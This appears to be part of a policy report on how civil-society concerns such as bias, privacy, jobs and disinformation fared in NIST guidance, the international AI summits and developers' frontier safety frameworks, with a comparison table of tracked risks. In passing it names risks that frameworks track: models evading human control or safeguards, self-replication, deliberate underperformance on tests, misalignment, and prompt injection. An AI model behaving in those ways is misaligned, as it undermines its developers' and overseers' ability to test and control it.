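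The groups got a change of wording on scope. NIST replaced the sentence that had named bias, discrimination and hallucination with a general statement that the guidance does not address all important risks, but it did not add those three risks to the practices. NIST gave no reason. Officials may have accepted that singling out bias sent a bad signal, or they may have wanted to avoid the subject five days before a new president took office. The second draft's glossary still gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as examples of what red teams look for in an AI system, though none of the seven objectives includes looking for discrimination.

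NIST gave disinformation less prominence in its second draft. The opening list of misuses in the first draft had included help with "deception and obfuscation". In the second, NIST replaced that phrase with "harmful or dangerous content" and gave sexual abuse images as the examples. CDT and Data & Society had asked for more attention to people who use models to manipulate public information, and the deleted phrase was the item on the list closest to this concern.

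NIST also removed the practice of setting a level of unacceptable risk for each threat. Developers were instead to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards. OpenAI similarly attaches safeguards to its "High" level, but NIST did not ask developers to set such levels. The first draft advised a developer that could not manage a risk to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release, while the second mentioned only modifying or delaying it. CDT and Data & Society had wanted the reasoning behind the thresholds made public. The second draft asked developers to record more of their reasoning but no longer asked for the thresholds.

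According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented. NIST highlighted five changes: more detail on evaluations, new appendices on cyber and on chemical and biological risk, more emphasis on marginal risk (the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do), better treatment of open models, and advice for the rest of the supply chain. None of the five changes is about bias or privacy.

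Several organisations claimed some credit for the result. CDT (2025) was pleased that NIST had taken up several of its themes, especially the advice for organisations other than developers. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also noted changes in line with its earlier feedback. The SIIA, a software industry association, had asked NIST to allow for differences between models and to admit where the science was weak, and NIST did both to some degree. When a trade association and a civil-rights group want the same change, the published texts can't show which of them, if either, persuaded the officials.

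CDT then softened its position. In its comments on the second draft, this time without Data & Society, it wrote that it would be "impractical for a single document to cover every type of risk". It thanked the institute for making the limits of the guidance more explicit, although NIST had stopped naming the best-known exclusions. CDT still asked for independent experts, including social scientists, at every stage, documentation that its intended readers could use, and monitoring that respects users' privacy. It also urged developers not to treat the exclusions as a reason to stop working on bias, and pointed them to the other NIST guidance that covered it.

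### Why the other NIST text had a broad list

That other guidance was a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published in 2023. NIST issued the companion's final version on 26 July 2024, the same day as the misuse draft, as NIST AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Two of them match what developers track: information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and information security, which includes help with hacking. Another five concern what a model produces:

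- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- information integrity, which covers disinformation
- intellectual property

The remaining five are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias and homogenisation, "human-AI configuration" and "value chain and component integration". Homogenisation means that many systems start to give the same answers. Human-AI configuration covers people who trust a system too much or treat it as a person, and value chain and component integration covers outside data and software that a developer has not checked properly. NIST's list overlaps a lot with the Partnership on AI's chart, but it has no category for jobs or for the workers who label data.

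NIST published a broad risk list in the profile and a narrow one in the misuse guidance on the same day. The executive order partly explains the difference. It directed NIST to base the profile on an existing framework that already listed fairness and privacy as characteristics of trustworthy AI. The misuse guidance came from a separate instruction to write guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models, which the order defined by their danger to security, the economy and public health. A commenter who wanted the misuse guidance to cover bias was therefore arguing against the terms on which officials had started it.

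But the order left officials some choice over which risks to cover, and the list they chose resembled the developers' own. The order called for guidelines on "safety, security, and trustworthiness", and trustworthiness could have included bias. NIST added sexual deepfakes, which are not among the order's three examples of dangerous capability. It also limited the guidance to deliberate misuse, which left out the danger that a model might evade human control on its own, although evasion of human control is one of the three examples.

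The two texts were also developed differently. More than 2,500 people took part in the public working group behind the profile, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*. NIST then revised the profile through public comments and workshops, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In such a large group, most concerns will have an advocate. Adding a risk also took little work, because the profile consists of suggested actions that any organisation, from a bank to a model developer, can pick from. In the misuse guidance, each threat would need its own threat profile, tests and red team.

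Inclusion on the broad list did not guarantee detailed advice, however. *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (Oduro 2024) compared the profile with the draft that NIST had released for comment that April, and found that the recommendations on bias had become less specific. NIST had cut back its recommendations on including experts from several disciplines, involving affected people and testing for discrimination. Oduro, a policy analyst at Data & Society, accepted that such a long draft needed trimming. NIST had reduced the whole profile from more than 400 suggested actions to just over 200, so it may not have cut the advice on bias more than the advice on other subjects.

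Oduro's larger complaint was that discrimination should not be in "a separate bucket." Because it was separate, a frontier developer's handling of bias depended on which of the profile's suggested actions the company chose to adopt.

### A new administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The following month the White House asked the public which policies should have priority in a new AI Action Plan. The question was more open than NIST's, since there was no draft to correct, and the White House received over 10,000 comments by the March deadline.

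After Senate leaders published a roadmap for AI policy in 2024, a coalition of civil-society groups responded with a "shadow report" demanding enforceable laws on racial justice, labour, privacy, climate change and other subjects. Access Now complained in *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people* that the 30-page roadmap mentioned bias only three times, twice in the appendix. The roadmap was already final, so the coalition could not influence its text.

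In July 2025, labour, consumer, environmental and civil-rights groups published a "People's AI Action Plan" just before the White House released its official plan. They called for a policy that put the public ahead of large technology companies. The official plan moved away from most of their concerns. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It also prioritised evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, with cyberattacks and weapons as the main examples. The plan did address jobs, mainly through training and government research. Unions had raised the issue for years, but so had many companies and politicians, and nothing in the plan shows that the groups' comments were the reason it was included.

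By then the Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted him as saying it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also focus on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The groups that wrote to Raimondo had also asked the government to put demonstrated harms first, but they meant discrimination, lost benefits and wrongful arrests.

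Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he accused earlier officials of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie instead called the centre a continuation of the institute's core mission.

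On the risks that developers track, MacKenzie's reading fits the record. The institute had already organised its guidance around weapons and cyberattack, and the new centre kept both. The institute had done little about discrimination, so the renaming ended little existing work on it, but it made the centre much less likely to take up the subject later. When CDT, Data & Society and EPIC joined the institute's consortium of outside organisations, they had all hoped it would do so.

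In April 2026, NIST's catalogue page still listed the July 2024 edition of its generative AI profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). NIST's published list of 12 risks therefore still included harmful bias and environmental impacts nine months after the White House had told the agency to revise the profile's parent framework.

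## What did civil-society groups ask for at the international AI summits?

NIST let anyone comment on its drafts, but at the international AI summits, governments negotiated the closing statements among themselves, and groups needed an invitation from the host to speak. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, twelve civil-society participants published a joint statement criticising the summit's focus.

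### The communiqué from Bletchley Park

Seven organisations and five individuals signed. They included CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so not all the critics doubted that such risks were real.

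CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) argued that existing AI systems were already harming people, whatever frontier models might do later. Its examples were software that influences workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about social benefits, biometric checks in migration and schools, and image analysis that affects medical diagnoses. It said there was a decade of evidence of discrimination, privacy and security failures, weak competition and "informational harms". It did not mention environmental damage, which the Partnership on AI had included in its chart the week before.

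Few of these examples require a foundation model. Employers and welfare offices were using scoring software long before ChatGPT, and a developer's policy for testing its most capable model would not cover most of it. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws and then pass new ones requiring independent testing at every stage, with legal liability, redress for people who are harmed, and penalties that regulators could impose. They did not ask developers to broaden their testing policies. They argued that safety rules had helped innovation in medicines, cars and aircraft, and that voluntary measures had already proved a poor substitute for binding rules.

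These groups asked for law at Bletchley and did not get it in Britain, so the narrow frameworks should not be treated as a refusal of their request. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, written about six months after the summit, observed that most governments other than China and the European Union had chosen not to regulate advanced AI with binding rules.

The signatories also asked that any international institute that might come out of the summit study AI where people use it, as well as in the laboratory. They wanted its research to be independent of industry, with access to data on terms that regulators and researchers set. They said governments should not wait for the institute's findings before making transparency and testing compulsory.

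The signatories complained that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the civil-society groups working on AI. They particularly wanted more people from outside the rich countries. Their own list had the same gap, since the signatories were based in Britain and the United States, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023).

### A risk that no model test can find

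Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, spoke to government leaders and company executives on the second day. Her speech, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), focused on the concentration of power in a few companies, a risk missing from the Partnership on AI's chart and later from NIST's list of 12. She argued that each larger model needs more computing power and data, and that few firms control either. Nvidia had a near monopoly on chips, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated the cloud. She warned that this would weaken democracy and leave the financial system dependent on a few suppliers.

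Concentrated ownership of the AI industry is a plausible harm, but it fits badly into a frontier safety framework. Testing a model can show whether it helps someone make a pathogen, but not whether the industry has too few owners. Competition authorities are better placed to address that problem, and Kak pointed to the American and British ones.

She also responded to the prime minister's announcement that companies had pledged to allow testing of models before release. She welcomed independent testing but called the agreement fragile until lawmakers put it into national rules. She asked why a developer would change a product in a way that hurt its profits, and what would happen to systems already on the market. She wanted evaluators to have the money, access and legal protection to do the job, and companies to face real consequences when evaluators found a problem.

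Kak asked more broadly, "safety for whom?" She cited US Vice President Kamala Harris, who had argued the day before that an AI system's mistake can be existential for one person, such as an elderly patient who loses health cover or someone wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition. Kak described herself as one of "woefully few" civil-society voices in the room and hoped the next summits, in South Korea and France, would be more representative.

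### Why the organisers chose the frontier

As host, the UK government explained its reasoning in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit. Officials argued that a model's capabilities are the "key driver of risk", so rules should apply to the handful of companies with the most capable models. They said broader demands might stifle innovation among firms whose systems carried less risk. They also said the technology was moving fast, and that the OECD, the G7 and standards bodies were already working on other parts of the problem.

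The groups disputed the first of these premises. A crude benefits algorithm can still cut off thousands of people, because the harm depends on who uses it and whether anyone can appeal. Capability is a much better guide to the danger of bioweapons or cyberattacks, since a weak model gives an attacker little help. The government's argument therefore supports a short list for the most capable models, but not leaving other systems without rules.

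Governments did acknowledge the wider concerns. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the countries called fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights, among other issues, critically important and urgent, then turned to the "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The declaration imposed no duty on any company.

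### Britain's advice to test for societal harms

The government's paper went further than the declaration. It described nine processes for managing frontier AI, and under model evaluation it advised developers to "evaluate models for societal harms", such as bias and discrimination. The same list included tests for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself. Developers were to check whether a model produced harmful stereotypes and whether it might discriminate when used to inform decisions. Officials cautioned, for this test alone, that people define bias differently in different contexts. They also wanted outside evaluators with expertise in fairness and psychological harm as well as catastrophic risk.

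Under the paper's proposals, such a test could have affected a release. The first process, "responsible capability scaling", was essentially a frontier safety framework, and officials described test results as a necessary input to it. They suggested that developers consult outside stakeholders on the thresholds, partly because the harm might fall disproportionately on particular groups. A company could have followed this advice by setting a limit on discrimination, but the officials' own examples of thresholds were cyberattacks and fraud.

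None of it was compulsory. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and left each company to judge what applied to it.

Companies published their own policies on the same day, at the request of the UK government, which had asked them about the nine processes. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and the government also lists a reply from Inflection, a chatbot maker. Societal harm was only one part of one practice under model evaluation, so a company could answer under every heading without discussing discrimination.

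In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six of the replies. Fifteen researchers gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 42 practices. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75 each, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

These scores do not show which companies covered societal harms in their responses, because the reviewers gave no separate result for them. A company that scored zero on the relevant practice would have lost only 2 of 84 points. Anthropic scored particularly well on capability scaling because it alone had published a policy, and that policy covered only catastrophic risks. So a developer could lead the ranking with a framework that left out the societal harms the government had listed. The reviewers found that no company met the practice of inviting outsiders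 to assess its training data, and such data is one source of the bias that the government wanted developers to test for.

### Paris, and a new name for Britain's institute

The frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. France gave that meeting a much broader agenda. About 60 countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which covered AI's energy use, its effect on jobs, risks to the integrity of information, and the need to avoid market concentration. This included part of what Kak had asked for, but the statement did not require developers to test for any of these things or change their frameworks.

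The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. In a letter that July to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) explained that the government agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, but thought the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. At the time of the summit, the government had also complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Neither objection concerned the passages on jobs or the environment, but the government evidently did not value them enough to sign.

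Three days after the summit ended, Britain narrowed the work of its testing body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute, which the government set up around the time of Bletchley, originally based its testing on a government discussion paper that named misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems as the key areas of risk. The societal impacts it listed for testing included how far a model can manipulate what people believe.

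The AI Security Institute took that name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government made a similar change to its own institute four months later.

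The institute had never been able to stop a release, and it relied on access that developers gave voluntarily, so a finding of bias could have influenced them only through publicity or persuasion. But it was one of the few public bodies that could examine frontier models before the public used them, and CDT and the others had asked in 2023 for such bodies to look beyond the laboratory. After Kyle's announcement, the risks the government focused on in frontier models were much closer to those on the developers' own lists.

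### New Delhi and Geneva

The next summit was the AI Impact Summit, held in India in February 2026. The Indian government organised the preparations around people, planet and progress, with working groups on skills, social inclusion, access to computing resources, efficient AI, and safe and trusted AI. Societal issues were therefore near the centre of the programme, but mostly in terms of spreading AI's benefits more widely. That is different from requiring developers to test their models for discrimination, which a summit declaration cannot do unless a legislature turns it into law.

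The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, came closer to resolving the complaint about who was invited. The General Assembly had created it in 2025, along with the UN scientific panel on AI, as a forum for all member states and other interested parties. Its subjects include human rights and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI, but not military uses. Under the Assembly's terms, the Dialogue holds discussions, which its co-chairs summarize. It has no power over companies, so it cannot enforce anything despite its wider membership.

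The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, issued two days before Bletchley, was slightly stronger. It is also voluntary, but it asks developers to look for harmful bias and discrimination as well as weapons and cyber risks. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the OECD runs a reporting system for the code, and companies have submitted their first reports. Many of these companies had also made the Seoul commitments. Outsiders can use the reports to compare companies' claims, which no summit declaration allows, but a company that reports little on bias faces no penalty.

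### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leaders of AI companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text with participants in confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication.

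Several of the principles concern society, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). They are that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it should expand fulfilling work and access to education for young and disadvantaged people. Another is that power over the technology should be accountable, and Kak had made roughly the same point three years earlier. None of the ten headline principles mentions discrimination or privacy.

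It is doubtful whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes participants from these companies as contributors and lists no signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a reposted commentary and a weaker source, reports that the companies agreed to the principles without formally signing them. Signing would have changed little, because the foundation states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and Freedom Bunker found no enforcement or reporting requirement.

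The firmest wording concerns dangers that developers already track. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III diez principios* (2026) relays a passage from the Guardian saying that absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement, and that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. There is no comparable limit for fair sharing or fulfilling work.

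One possible exception is the rule, reported by Freedom Bunker, that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain genuinely human. The rule is close to Kak's examples of the patient and the prisoner. A health insurer or court that followed it would protect people from some of the harms in the 2023 communiqué. But the insurer or court would have to apply it, and developers' tests and thresholds would not change.

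The confidential drafting also makes influence impossible to trace. Unlike NIST, Ditchley published only a finished text, and it thanked people from civil society without naming their organisations. Rights or labour groups may have asked for the passages on work and fairness, but the King, who has long campaigned on the environment, and the companies might have included them anyway.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. Like the Bletchley signatories, he concluded that companies cannot go on deciding alone. Huang had argued in September that each company is responsible for safe deployment.

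The British government now wants a global agreement between states, which Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes G20 leaders will ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He told a parliamentary committee that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". Most developers already include loss of control in their risk lists.

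## Which items from the broader lists reached developers' frameworks?

Neither NIST nor the summits could require developers to add risks to their frameworks, so a risk was included only if the company chose to add it or a law required it. Few risks from the broader lists were added. Of the 16 risks on the Partnership on AI's October 2023 map, most large developers now track two, which are help with malicious acts such as making a bioweapon and automated crime such as cyberattack. Disinformation is partly covered, under the name of manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no risk category for any of the other 13, although NVIDIA and Cohere have weaker entries on discrimination.

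The Partnership can't take credit for the two items that most developers track. Anthropic published its first framework, which covered biological weapons, five weeks before the map came out, and the map mentions both items only as examples in brackets.

### The map beside the frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two documents, one voluntary and one for regulators. OpenAI's voluntary document is the *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025), and its document for regulators is the *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026). Anthropic's voluntary document is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose fifth version of 2026 took effect on 8 July. Its document for regulators is the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic describes as its response to California's law and other rules. Google DeepMind has one document, now at version 3.1 (2026).

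The other texts are older. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of company policies, dates Meta's framework to 14 July 2025 and xAI's to 20 August 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere published theirs around the Paris summit of February 2025. Any of these six companies may have revised its framework since, and California's law gives the largest of them a reason to.

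OpenAI has said it will rewrite its voluntary framework. Its *Safety* newsroom page showed no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the April 2025 text appears to be still in use.

In the table, "tracked" means the company sets a threshold for the risk, and "named" means it lists the risk without one. A dash means the risk has no category of its own.

| Risk on the Partnership's map | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Other developers |
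|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for malicious acts, such as bioweapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon; named by xAI, NVIDIA |
| Automated crime, such as cyberattack | Tracked | In the compliance document | Tracked | Tracked by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon; named by xAI, NVIDIA |
| Disinformation | Named, as manipulation | In the compliance document, as manipulation | Tracked provisionally, as manipulation | Named by NVIDIA, as persuasion |
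| Bias and discrimination | — | — | — | Named by NVIDIA; Cohere under "ordinary use" |
| Non-consensual imagery | — | — | — | Cohere names child sexual exploitation |
| Hallucination | — | — | — | Cohere in part, under "ordinary use" |
| Toxicity and hate speech | — | — | — | — |
| Impersonation or fraud | — | — | — | — |
| Automated surveillance | — | — | — | — |
| Loss of privacy | — | — | — | — |
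| Treating a chatbot as a person, over-reliance | — | — | — | — |
| Poor robustness | — | — | — | — |
| Data and model vulnerabilities | Safeguard only | Safeguard only | Safeguard only | — |
| Environmental damage | — | — | — | — |
| Effect on jobs | — | — | — | — |
| Treatment of data workers | — | — | — | — |

Cohere's "ordinary use" category is so loosely drawn that it might take in a few more rows, such as toxic output.

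The cyberattack row obscures a difference between Anthropic's two documents. Its voluntary policy sets four thresholds: help for people with basic training in making known chemical or biological weapons, expert-level help in developing new ones, AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. It sets none for cyberattack, which appears in the compliance document instead. Someone who read only the better-known voluntary policy would conclude that Anthropic doesn't track a risk that nearly every other large developer does.

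A few of the dashes hide something close to the Partnership's concern, and jobs are the best example. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The first condition tests whether a model can do people's jobs, but Anthropic set the threshold because very fast research could upset the balance of power between states and bring the other dangers sooner. A model that replaced most call-centre staff but could do no research would fall far short of the threshold, although the Partnership wrote its guideline on severe labour-market risk for that sort of case.

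Security is another item that the frameworks only partly cover. The Partnership's label covers poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Developers do work on both weaknesses. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and search the logs for, among other things, training data that conflict with the published principles it trains its models on, which could expose some poisoning. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models and limits who can access them. These measures protect against theft and sabotage, mostly to keep dangerous models under control. A company could take all of them and still sell an assistant that leaks a customer's emails after a prompt injection.

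Fraud is left out for a different reason. OpenAI's cyber scale for regulators has three tiers. At the lowest tier, a model offers little beyond public resources or helps with known methods of attack. At the next, it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The highest matches the Critical level that Astra reached. A model could become much better at writing thousands of convincing scam letters to pensioners without moving up a tier, because this kind of fraud may not involve attacking a computer.

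Developers' frameworks also cover three risks for which the Partnership's map has no label. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement and that Google DeepMind covers machine-learning research and, provisionally, misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### What SaferAI's graders found

The table compares one list with nine developers. Stelling and colleagues looked more closely at their twelve companies, grading each on 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A grade of 0 meant the company did not mention the matter, and 100 per cent meant it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked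 it for consistency.

The study has some limits. Grading a vague sentence takes judgement, though the researchers published their reasoning and the quotations behind every grade. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24 per cent. Companies have also partly replaced the texts that were graded. Anthropic's leading score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, because the scoring ended before the February 2026 rewrite. The researchers also left out the Frontier Compliance Framework because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. The version of Google DeepMind's framework they scored already included harmful manipulation.

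Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four risk domains from the same list of cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. In practice, loss of control often meant the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four domains. OpenAI scored highest on the criterion for covering known risks, with 63 per cent, partly because it splits autonomy into separate problems such as self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests. Google DeepMind followed with 43 per cent.

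Most companies did not explain what they had left out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on giving reasons for exclusions. No company published estimates of severity and probability, so outsiders cannot check how companies ranked risks, or whether they compared discrimination with bioweapons at all. OpenAI has since written that it estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, though not yet for manipulation.

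The Partnership's first guideline is to scan for risks that nobody has listed yet. Every company in the SaferAI study scored between 0 and 10 per cent on the equivalent criterion, because none committed to a process for finding new risk domains. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teams might find some, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". This gap is harder to excuse than a missing entry on carbon emissions, because even a developer who cares only about mass casualties should want to find the dangers it has not thought of.

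Some companies may do this work without promising it. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper. But companies can also weaken their written commitments, even on severe risks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released that July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds in testing. This is why the table lists xAI as naming the two most widely tracked risks but not tracking them.

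The study did not measure how well frameworks cover societal harm. It suggests four domains: cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. A company could therefore do very well on coverage with no entry on bias, jobs or the environment. SaferAI, one of the developers' harsher critics in civil society, measures coverage against a list nearly as short as theirs.

### Discrimination at NVIDIA, ordinary use at Cohere

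The chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes its own AI models, names unlawful discrimination at scale as a hazard in its framework, alongside cyberattack, weapons and persuasion. This is the clearest case of a societal harm on a frontier developer's list.

The entry is weaker than a tracked risk. It leads to a more detailed staff assessment before release, but no stated amount of discrimination blocks the release. The words "unlawful" and "at scale" also narrow it. A hiring model that marked down thousands of applicants from one ethnic group would qualify in most countries, but one that marked down everybody from a poor district might not, because many anti-discrimination laws don't protect people on that ground. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise less than this on discrimination in their frameworks.

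I think NVIDIA probably took the idea of including discrimination from the first draft of the EU's code of practice, though similar wording and timing are weak evidence. That draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess, and NVIDIA published its framework about three months later. The Partnership's map had included "bias and discrimination" more than a year before NVIDIA's framework, but its wording is less similar. NVIDIA could also have drawn on its own published principles for trustworthy AI, or on the law, since any firm that sells to employers and banks has to think about discrimination claims.

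Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models mainly to businesses, divides its risks into malicious use and harm in ordinary use. The second covers unintended harm, such as an inaccurate or discriminatory answer that damages a person or a group. No other developer in the table has a category so close to what the Partnership called societal risks. Cohere's category probably reflects its business more than any outside list, because a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers worries much more about wrong or unfair answers than about pathogens.

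Cohere also came last in the SaferAI study, with 8 per cent overall. Its framework leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI, which Cohere considers too poorly researched, and makes few firm commitments. So the company with the broadest category has one of the least demanding frameworks. Listing ordinary harms doesn't oblige Cohere to measure them to any particular standard, and nothing in the SaferAI grades suggests that it does.

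Cohere also lists child sexual exploitation among malicious uses. The Partnership's map includes non-consensual imagery but has no label for abuse of children. NIST's draft guidance on misuse listed sexual images of children in July 2024, some months before Cohere's framework appeared. Neither document is needed to explain Cohere's entry, because such material is a crime almost everywhere and AI companies were filtering for it before anyone wrote a frontier framework. The risk also fits badly with capability thresholds. A developer can reasonably wait to see whether a model is good at virology before building special safeguards, but it would not accept any level of skill at producing abuse images.

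NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks include discrimination, had nobody in the Partnership's working group, although either may have contributed in some other way. The frontier developers that did have staff in the group left discrimination out of their frameworks. This suggests that helping to write the broad list did not make companies more likely to adopt its items, though two companies are too few to prove much.

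### Persuasion goes out and manipulation comes in

Disinformation has had the most eventful history of the 16. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and the model's own autonomy. OpenAI rated each category from low to critical, both before and after applying safeguards. For persuasion, a medium rating meant that a model wrote about as persuasively as an ordinary newspaper article. A high rating meant that it matched a leader who can change a whole country's mind, and a critical rating meant that it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

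These persuasion levels were vivid but hard to test. A laboratory can compare a model's text with a newspaper article by asking volunteers whether their opinions changed, but it has no similar way to compare a model with national leaders. That may be part of why OpenAI dropped the category, though the reason it gave in April 2025 was that many of the problems needed solutions across society.

OpenAI assigned persuasion to its usage rules, its misuse investigations and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The investigations have continued, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a post on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI. Reaction to the April 2025 revision, which removed persuasion, was mixed, according to Fortune (2025). Several specialists praised its clearer categories and its stronger emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

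By contrast, the final EU code of practice, published in July 2025, requires every signatory with a very advanced model to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That August, METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, updated a template framework for companies, basing it mainly on the code and using the same four categories. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September, Anthropic covered manipulation in its compliance document in December, and OpenAI did the same in May 2026.

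The code explains these additions more clearly for some companies than for others. It almost certainly explains those by OpenAI and Anthropic, because both say they wrote the documents to meet legal requirements. OpenAI describes its document as the public summary of the safety framework that the code asks for. Neither company has a manipulation threshold in its voluntary framework.

Google DeepMind's motives are harder to judge. It added manipulation to its main framework and gave it a threshold, when a mention might have satisfied regulators. It presented the addition as building on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, but the addition also came two months after the code. The research and the code probably both played a part, since a company that already had researchers on the problem would find it easier to turn a legal duty into a threshold than one that had just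 moved the subject elsewhere.

No version of the entry covers everything the Partnership meant by disinformation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. This definition covers a troll farm but not the slow build-up of falsehoods that no one directs.

Civil society may have influenced the code's list. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety and security chapter was drafted over several rounds, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts, and its drafters had to work within legal constraints. Items from the broader lists could have reached the frameworks this way, through a regulator, but the statement doesn't show which group, if any, got manipulation onto the list. Under the code, signatories are also meant to consider risks beyond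 the four it names, including risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. In the documents they wrote for regulators, OpenAI and Anthropic covered only those four.

In the introduction to its document for regulators, OpenAI lists one broad source, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, among the influences on its approach, along with METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. NIST's framework treats fairness and privacy as marks of a trustworthy system, but neither became a risk category for OpenAI. If OpenAI took anything specific from NIST, it was presumably method.

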